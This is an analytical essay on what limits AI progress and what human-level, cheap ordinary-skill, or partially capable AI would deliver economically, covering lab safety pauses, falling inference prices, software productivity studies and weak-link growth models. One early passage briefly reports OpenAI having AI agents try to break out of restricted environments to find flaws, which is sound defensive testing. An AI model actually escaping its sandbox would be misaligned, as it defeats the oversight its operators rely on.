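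Anthropic was still holding back in early December. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Its existing models remain available.

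Stopping all frontier work for six weeks a year would reduce that year's progress by about 12%, or by less if other research continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved over 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, so its delay may set the company back by more than six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay at one company may therefore change who is ahead more than it slows the industry.

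Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). When a generation takes six months, a two-week wait makes little difference, especially as researchers can keep using the previous model. The wait would matter far more if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks. If each generation had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.

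More research effort can shorten a pause if it goes into safety. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. But outsiders can't easily tell when the safeguards are good enough. METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in OpenAI's internal system, but had not verified the company's fixes when they published in October.

OpenAI now wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. It cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such limits would cap AI capability if companies followed them, at least until safeguards improved.

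In the table below, a ceiling is a level or pace that AI can't exceed while the limit lasts.

| Limit | Position in late 2026 | What more research effort could do | Slows growth or sets a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for verifiable tasks | Laboratories generate much of their own | Build better checkers and practice environments | Slows growth |
| Data for other tasks | Experts are scarce and much knowledge is unrecorded | Improve sample efficiency | Slows growth, but sets a ceiling on skills for which no data exists |
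| Chips, memory and power | Chip rental prices rose early in the year, but METR saw no serious compute shortage ahead at Anthropic | Get more from each chip and each unit of electricity | Slows growth |
| Capital | Anthropic has raised a record sum, but investors are more nervous | Make AI more profitable or cheaper to build | Slows growth, with a ceiling on AI's share of the economy |
| Length of training runs | Three months or more at the frontier | Find methods that need fewer steps | Sets a ceiling on the pace of new generations |
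| Tests on living systems and real-world feedback | Some results take years | Reduce the number of trials and find earlier signs of success | Sets a ceiling on the pace of each round of testing |
| Deliberate restraint | OpenAI has resumed training, while Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run until at least January | Improve safeguards | Pauses slow growth, while binding capability limits would set a ceiling |

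## What would human-level AI deliver if it cost more than a person?

A company could build an AI system that does a job as well as a skilled person but costs more to run than the person would cost to hire. Most employers would go on hiring people. A few would pay the extra, and if AI laboratories were among them, the system's work there might help to lower the cost of running it.

Today's systems mostly cost less than a person for the tasks they can do, but they can't yet do much of what a job includes. In one comparison, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a task it can do, substantially less than a person. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted the institute's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The first system to meet such a standard may need far more computation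 than today's models, because it reasons for longer, tries each step several times or checks its own work.

### How many AI workers can the chips support?

The number of AI workers equals the available inference compute divided by the compute each worker needs. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, and an AI worker needs 500 chips to match one person. Each worker then costs $1,000 an hour, and a million chips can run 2,000 of them. If better methods cut the requirement to 50 chips, the same million chips run 20,000 workers at $100 an hour each. Buying ten times as many chips would also give 20,000 workers, but each would still cost $1,000 an hour.

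Hardware and methods are both improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure also reflects memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. One estimate puts the gain from better methods alone at about 3.2-fold a year, for models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. If both trends continued, the number of AI workers of a fixed quality could grow about 15-fold a year. But laboratories would probably use some of the capacity for larger models or longer reasoning, so the number would grow more slowly.

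### When would people hand over their tasks?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI models how a laboratory should divide work between people and AI. The laboratory has L human researchers and a fixed stock of chips, which can run enough AI to do the work of X researchers. AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and only people can do the rest. On tasks that both can do, people and AI are interchangeable. Different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61, so neglecting one kind of task holds back the whole project.

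The laboratory does best if it spreads effort evenly over all the tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 people and AI equivalent to another 1,000, and AI can do 90% of the tasks. An even spread puts the equivalent of 200 people on each tenth of the tasks, so the AI covers only half of the tasks. People do the 10% that AI can't do and another 40% that it could.

People leave the tasks that AI can do only when

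X/(L + X) ≥ α

In this example, X would have to reach 9,000. Below the threshold, research output is simply L + X. Above it, AI does everything it can, people concentrate on the rest, and output is

[α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table gives the output from these formulas, where 1 is what the people would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to a tenth of the staff | Equal to the staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff | Unlimited |
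|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 68 | 367 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 101 | About 134,000 |

If AI is so expensive that the laboratory can run only a little of it, raising the share of tasks it can do from 50% to 99% adds nothing. Either way, the laboratory gets the equivalent of a modest round of hiring. Once AI labour is plentiful, the tasks it can't do limit output instead.

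The model takes the laboratory's staff and chips as given, so it doesn't include prices. For tasks that both people and AI can do, a laboratory that could freely hire people or rent chips would use AI only if the AI cost no more than a person for the same output. AI would therefore replace people only if it were competitively priced or suitable people were scarce.

Tadepalli also uses the model to ask whether research could keep accelerating with fixed staff and chips. The supply of AI labour and the range of tasks it can do would both have to grow fast enough, which means the returns to efficiency and capability must each exceed 1. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that varied the inputs, efficiency had the lower return 80% of the time and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of runs, though he warns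 against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

On these estimates, the cost of AI labour is more likely to hold back an acceleration than the range of tasks AI can do. The capability estimate is less convincing than the cost estimate. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people, a figure he derives from the lengths of 96 test tasks. But the tasks that laboratories find hardest to hand over may be hard for reasons other than length. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

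### How long would a tenfold gap last?

Suppose a human-level system costs $1,000 an hour and the person it could replace costs $100. If the system's price falls by a factor of d each year, it will cost the same as the person after 12 × ln 10/ln d months.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, the system would break even in 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI found that the price per token fell much faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. At 50-fold a year, within that range, the system would break even in about 7 months. Epoch AI also found that matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year.

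A lower price per token doesn't help much if newer models use more tokens for each answer. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI therefore calculated the cost of all the tokens used to answer a question. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that this cost fell about 13-fold a year from 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a hard science test at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question.

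A price index from Oxford shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the total change came in two months when new models arrived, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

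| Price being measured | Annual fall | Time until $1,000 becomes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of benchmark performance (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 times | 12 to 17 months |
| A token at GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40 times | 7 to 8 months |
| A benchmark question, including all tokens (Emberson and Roodman) | 13 times | 11 months |
| A token across the market, at constant capability (Zhu) | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |

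The estimates differ partly because they assume different buyers. Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu follows posted prices across the whole market and gives every listing the same weight, however many people use it. In a smaller sample from 2025, weighting models by use raised the measured price decline from about 7-fold to 22-fold a year. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Zhu left out six that may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but two of the three calculation methods gave a decline less than half as fast.

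The index is least informative about the price of completed work, which is what employers care about most. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, estimated the change in price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. One estimate is a rise of about 36% a year, with a 95% interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The task data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman used to trace the lowest costs, so the data can't refute the 13-fold estimate.

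### Work worth $1,000 an hour

People's pay varies with their expertise, but a chip costs the same whether the model on it answers customers' emails or reviews a patent. A human-level system at $1,000 an hour would therefore compete first with the most expensive specialists. It might cost ten times as much as a bookkeeper and still be cheaper than a lawyer who charges $1,500 an hour. It could also do work for which no specialist is available.

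Urgency can also justify paying more for AI than for a person. If a stopped production line loses $50,000 an hour, a system that finds the fault an hour sooner than the available engineers saves $50,000, which can outweigh its higher fee. AI has an advantage in urgent work because it can start at once, work through the night, and run as several copies that test different explanations at the same time.

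Research can be worth a high price because a proof or a better training method has to be found only once, and other people can then copy it. A bookkeeper, by contrast, has to process every invoice separately. But if suitable researchers are available at $100 an hour and can finish in time, a laboratory should hire them instead of a more expensive AI, however valuable the result would be. Expensive AI makes sense when good researchers are scarce, when speed matters or when people have already tried and failed.

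Open problems in mathematics fit this description well. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AIs 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The AIs worked without human help and had to write proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. If Astra used its whole budget on every problem, the two solutions cost $20,400, or $10,200 each. That would pay for 102 hours of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour, which seems cheap for solving a problem that mathematicians had left open.

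Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, puts the total cost, including the other AIs' failed attempts, at more than $220,000, or about $110,000 per problem solved. Five AIs, each limited to $300 per problem, could have spent at most $102,000 in one pass, so the total presumably includes other runs. A buyer who already knew which model to use would pay much less, but someone has to pay for the tests that identify it.

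OpenAI has published a far lower figure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that solving ten problems took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 each. The $2,000 covers only the solutions OpenAI found, and one of its researchers acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their benchmark's list of problems in advance to avoid this difficulty.

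The use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers shows how much an employer will pay for AI when skilled people are scarce. Patel reports that in the summer of 2026, the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 worth of agents a day to more than $7,000. At $100 an hour, $7,000 would pay almost nine people for an eight-hour day. These are list prices, and one researcher may run many agents at once, so the figures are not the price of one AI worker. But they show that a laboratory can find heavy spending on AI worthwhile long before AI replaces its researchers.

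### What would happen to wages and output at first?

At $1,000 an hour, an AI worker costs $2 million for a 2,000-hour working year. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would pay for 25,000 of them. If their work were worth what customers paid for it, it would equal less than 0.2% of annual American output, which is roughly $30 trillion. At $1 an hour, the same revenue would pay for 25 million workers.

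Most people's wages would not be under direct pressure either. An employer can't credibly threaten to replace somebody who costs $100 an hour with a system that costs $1,000. The system's price sets a rough upper limit on what people can charge for the same work, so it would first affect specialists who earn more than $1,000 an hour, then more occupations as the price fell. Some effects could come earlier, for example if students avoided a profession they expected AI to take over.

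Even cheap AI workers would change the economy only in large numbers. Epoch AI notes that about 7 million digital workers would be too few to drive explosive growth, even if they could fully replace people, because the world's workforce is about a hundred times larger. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the data centres being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If a human-level worker needed ten times the compute of one of those agents, the same data centres could support only a tenth as many.

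Research could change sooner, because few people do it. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers and engineers, so 25,000 AI workers of similar skill would be a very large addition. A new drug or a better battery could also raise output across the economy while the AI that helped find it was still too expensive for most employers. But the drug would need trials and the battery would need a factory, so the gain would take years.

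### Must the expensive phase be short?

Recent price trends suggest that expensive AI soon becomes cheap, and its price seems to fall fastest at first. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, AI that cost ten times as much as a person would match the person's cost in about 6 months, and at the slower rate in about 18.

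Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. As Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, the price of a given level of AI performance may then fall faster than the cost of producing it. If most of the $1,000 went on chips and electricity, competition could remove little of it, and any large drop in price would require better methods or cheaper hardware. Better methods alone, at an estimated 3.2-fold improvement a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), would close the gap in about two years.

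A shortage of chips could keep human-level AI expensive even as methods improved. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A human-level system would add to that demand, because every employer willing to pay $1,000 an hour for it would be competing for the same chips.

Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the cost of whole jobs. A developer can train a small, cheap model to do well on a known test, and work that passes a test can still be unacceptable. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. If half of the output is unusable, each acceptable result costs twice as much, not including the cost of checking.

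Long jobs make this problem much worse. Suppose a system has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, an assumption Tadepalli takes from Toby Ord. If it succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks and has to start again after every failure, a task of h hours takes 2^(h/10) attempts on average. At $10 for each hour of human work it attempts, the system is cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour for tasks of up to 33 hours. Cutting its price tenfold raises that limit to only 66 hours. Doubling the length of task it completes half the time, from 10 hours to 20, has the same effect. For long jobs, better reliability can matter more than a large fall in price, although a system that saved its progress and noticed its mistakes would have to start again less often.

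Redwood Research tested the cost of longer tasks more directly. It measured the longest task that models had at least an even chance of completing on budgets fixed at 1/4 to 1/32 of what a person would cost. That length still doubled about every three months. This is the best evidence against a long phase in which human-level AI costs more than a person, because it measures ability and price together. But the tasks had clear instructions, and a real job may need many more attempts and much more checking.

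Epoch AI, replying to Ord about how long high inference costs will last, argues that some of the extra cost could remain after training improves. Harder tasks often need more steps, and more training doesn't seem to fit many more of those steps into each pass through the network. But Epoch AI also thinks developers have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since the early reasoning models, so long-run costs may be lower than those of the first systems.

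The length of the expensive phase also depends on the size of the cost gap between the AI and a person, which nobody can measure before a human-level system exists. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a 100-fold gap takes 2 to 3 years to close and a 1,000-fold gap takes 3 to 4. For a tenfold gap, one to two years is a reasonable guess, provided that whole jobs become cheaper at about the same rate as benchmark questions. Expensive AI researchers could shorten the wait. If they sped up the price decline from 5-fold to 25-fold a year, a tenfold gap would close in less than 9 months instead of 17. But they would need enough chips for their experiments, and would compete for those chips with every customer willing to pay $1,000 an hour.

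## What would cheap AI of only ordinary skill deliver?

Cheap AI of ordinary skill would do many jobs about as well as an average employee, perhaps for a dollar or two an hour, but could never match an expert. It could answer customers' questions, process invoices and fix common software bugs, but it couldn't invent a new type of battery or win a difficult court case. Companies could run millions of copies, so its value would depend on how far many average workers can make up for a lack of experts.

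### How many copies equal one expert?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the amount of work a laboratory gets from its AI researchers:

effective AI labour = C^γ·K

Here C is the model's capability and K is the inference compute, which determines how many copies can run. Doubling the number of copies doubles the work done. The exponent γ determines how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth.

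Cunningham and colleagues define C as e to the power of the model's ECI score, so the older estimate that an extra ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies corresponds to a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A lead of ten ECI points multiplies the work by e^(10γ), so it is worth 4.5 to 20 times as many copies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, so by this formula a laboratory would need 20 to 400 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match the work of one copy of GPT-5. Even at the lower figure, the older model would be better value only if each copy cost less than a twentieth as much to run.

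The range is wide and the evidence for it is poor. It relies on a 2023 report about trading training compute for inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues also had to divide one study's estimate by another's, although the studies used different tasks and generations of models.

The formula implies that enough copies of any model could match any better one, a more basic problem that a better estimate of γ would not fix. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli criticises standard models of research for a similar assumption. These models imply, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

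Whether more AI workers can make up for less skill depends on how their results combine. In a call centre, twice as many workers can answer twice as many calls. On a hard problem whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, many attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a system succeeds 1% of the time and its attempts are independent, 230 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, it needs about 23,000 attempts, and if it can never solve the problem, more attempts don't help. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would need more attempts than these figures suggest.

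Extra attempts help much less when nobody can easily recognise the right answer. A thousand average strategists may produce a thousand plausible plans but lack the judgement to choose among them. Having many average workers also helps little when there is only one chance, as in difficult surgery.

### Ordinary work or research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will be worth most in ordinary jobs. They start from American labour productivity, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth, to research and development (R&D). About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

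The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at 0.6, probably about five times the figure for R&D. On these numbers, 10% more labour would raise output by about 6%, and 10% more R&D would raise it by a little over 1%. The R&D figure may be too low, because other firms often benefit from a discovery without paying for it. But Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if R&D explained all productivity growth beyond the effect of extra equipment, its elasticity would be only about 0.3.

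They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. They judged that only six of 14 tasks done by medical scientists required abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others involved laboratory work, equipment or managing complicated studies. This is their own classification, and it applies less to AI research, which happens mostly on computers.

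Erdil has a financial interest in broad automation. He and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, according to the description of Patel's interview with them, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Both doubt that an intelligence explosion is plausible but expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, a co-author says he expects AI eventually to match or surpass people in virtually every kind of task, so this isn't a forecast for AI of ordinary skill.

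*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated research will probably matter more than broad automation. Research seems to reward ability more than most jobs do, so a much cleverer researcher may be vastly more productive than an average one. Science also depends on its best ideas, so a system that occasionally had brilliant ones could be useful even if it often made mistakes. The reply adds that AI research faces little regulation and that AI companies already have the knowledge and data to automate it. Even if broad automation added more to economic growth, a country that automated research on AI, chips and weapons might gain more power.

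A commenter on the reply objects that Erdil and Barnett consider only economic value, while a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its effect on economic output. This is a fair criticism of using growth figures to measure the value of research, but it doesn't show that AI could find a cure.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about AI of only ordinary skill. If research rewards exceptional ability, millions of average researchers would add little, so most of the benefit would have to come from ordinary work. Such AI could still help experts by taking over their routine tasks. But in Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of research tasks, even unlimited copies raise a laboratory's output less than sixfold.

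### What happened when code became cheap

Software offers the best evidence so far, because programmers already have plenty of AI help. Today's coding agents differ somewhat from the system imagined here, since they outperform average programmers at some tasks and fail at others. But they have made ordinary code cheap to produce, and researchers can track what happens to it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company that set out to double its engineers' productivity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, and merging it adds the changes to the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

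Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output 46% by April 2026. The gain was about 12% at first and grew as developers used the tools more.

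Developers chose when to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Estimates of the average effect from other statistical methods range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest are not clearly different from zero. The company also had many new projects and did not limit AI use, and the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on a typical company's gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated gain in older repositories was 12%, which could be due to chance.

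More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI from the first lines of code to the release of a new version, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. To estimate the effect of AI, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

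The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows how the combined gain shrinks as the work gets closer to users.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
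|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases excludes any effect of agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*. The study relies mainly on public code, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use. Its results are consistent with the doubling that He and colleagues observed. Both studies found large increases in pull requests, but He and colleagues didn't measure how much finished software resulted.

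### What absorbs the difference?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the first bottleneck was review. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

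The company relieved the bottleneck by automating part of the review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers may not reverse changes that cause slow-appearing defects or make the code harder to maintain.

Demirer and colleagues include review in their model of software production. When AI does the work at a stage and people check it, useful output is

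min(a, φh)

where a is the amount of work that AI produces, h is the hours people spend on review, and φ is how much AI work they can review per hour. If a reviewer can check eight hours' worth of ordinary work in one hour, one person can keep eight AI workers busy. A ninth adds nothing, however cheap it is. Skill matters here because better work takes less time to check. A system of ordinary skill may also be unable to judge difficult work, so a company would still need experts for that.

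Work must then pass through later stages, such as testing and release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Their formula gives the largest possible gain at the next stage from unlimited work at the one before:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage increase in the next stage's output when that stage receives 1% more work. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, doubling the supply of work raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. If θ is 0.9 instead, the gains are 68% and 115% respectively.

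These limits hold if people spend the same effort on each later stage as before. Over time, companies can move staff from writing code to the stages where work is piling up. Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends this, along with smaller teams and using AI to cut approval delays. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow even if the AI's skill doesn't improve, though the study can't show by how much.

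Even finished software may find few users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't increased in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, people may need more time to discover them, or people may not want to use many more apps.

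### Would it count as transformative?

The effect on the whole economy would depend heavily on robots, because much ordinary work is physical. We can roughly calculate how much by using Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.6 and supposing that AI multiplies one or more inputs by ten while the others stay fixed. We also assume that a third of all labour is done entirely at a computer, a share invented for this example.

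| What increases tenfold | Total increase in output | Extra growth per year if it takes 10 years | Extra growth per year if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer work, if it substitutes poorly for physical work (σ = 0.25) | 1.08 times | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Computer work, if it substitutes more easily (σ = 1) | 1.6 times | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| All work, including physical work by robots | 4 times | 15% | 4.7% |
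| All work, plus buildings and equipment | 10 times | 26% | 8% |

Without robots, cheap AI of ordinary skill would probably be important but not transformative. The first row uses the elasticity estimated for software, which may not apply to the whole economy. But even the second row shows a one-time gain of about 60% over ten years. With robots that could do ordinary physical work, the economy could change as much as it did in the industrial revolution, if companies could build enough of them.

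The last two rows are probably too high for this kind of AI because they are based on the assumption that all work is ordinary. A hospital with unlimited nurses and porters, for example, would still need surgeons. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many economic models predict growth of at least 20% a year if AI can automate every task. Cheap AI of ordinary skill would not be able to do that, even with excellent robots.

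The speed of adoption determines whether the same gain arrives abruptly or as a long boom. Companies have to reorganise around a new technology, and even enthusiastic developers at the software company needed about nine months of using AI to double their output. Other businesses have moved more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They were presumably thinking of the tools they knew, so their forecast is weak evidence about the effects of far cheaper and more reliable AI workers.

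Growth would depend partly on demand, since people wouldn't want ten times as much bookkeeping even if it were cheap. As ordinary services became cheaper, people would spend more of their money on other things. Output could keep growing if AI and robots could supply those too, but much of the extra capacity would go unused if people mostly wanted housing in popular places or care from another person.

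Transformative AI must also change the pace of science, and AI of ordinary skill would do this mainly indirectly. A much richer economy could pay for more laboratories, and more people could train as researchers if AI did the jobs they would otherwise take. Erdil and Barnett also expect a larger economy to become more productive through experience, without formal research. These effects could eventually be large, but they would take longer to arrive than gains from AI that does research itself.

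Cheap AI of ordinary skill could be transformative without leading directly to superintelligence, if robots were cheap, companies adopted them widely and people wanted what they produced. AI would be most likely to stay at that level if expert work required something AI still lacked and ordinary work did not need. Otherwise, laboratories could spend the revenue from millions of ordinary AI workers on the chips and researchers needed to build better AI.

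## What would AI deliver if it lacked some human abilities?

An AI system could outperform experts at most of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job alone. For example, an AI legal assistant that drafted perfect contracts but forgot its clients after each conversation would still need a lawyer to work with it.

Lacking one ability can keep an AI system from finishing many tasks. Suppose 15 of a job's 20 tasks depend a little on remembering past cases. A system without lasting memory could do nine tenths of the work in each of those 15 and finish none of them. If the employer can separate out the parts that need memory and give them to a person, the loss is small. But if those parts come up every few minutes, the person has to follow the whole job, and the system saves little time.

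### Weak links

Economists call a task that holds back all the others a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to the American economy. They treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.3, so unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. If AI does an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

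(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI could do all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and a third of output. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only 18%.

The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the people AI replaces never find other work. If all the freed resources moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would instead be 1/(1 − σ). The table compares the two cases for σ = 0.3.

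| Share of the economy that AI does without limit | Output if other tasks stay as they are | Output if all freed resources move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| A third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

The true figures probably lie between the two columns, since few accountants could quickly become electricians. In both columns, most of the gain comes after AI can do nearly everything. Going from 95% to 99% doubles output in one column and multiplies it by ten in the other.

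These figures depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited cognitive work would multiply output by 3.4 even if nobody changed jobs. People may also find another way to do a task that seems to require a missing ability. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by counting new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, but they moved from hand tools to ox-drawn ploughs and then to tractors.

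Historical evidence gives the argument some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. The figure falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation spread. Under either figure, extending machines to new tasks seems to have mattered more than improving them at old ones.

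*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to differing views on how much weak links limit growth. In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, and expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. Economists helped build that model, so the division between the camps isn't strict. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

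Weak links limit AI's benefits more than its harms. Every step must work to make a product, but breaking a single step may be enough to stop production. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of AI that is superhuman only at software engineering. It might do little for economic growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

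AI may be only partly capable for a short time. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, businesses could reorganise for it within a year, and there would be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, which would be a very large gain but not an industrial revolution.

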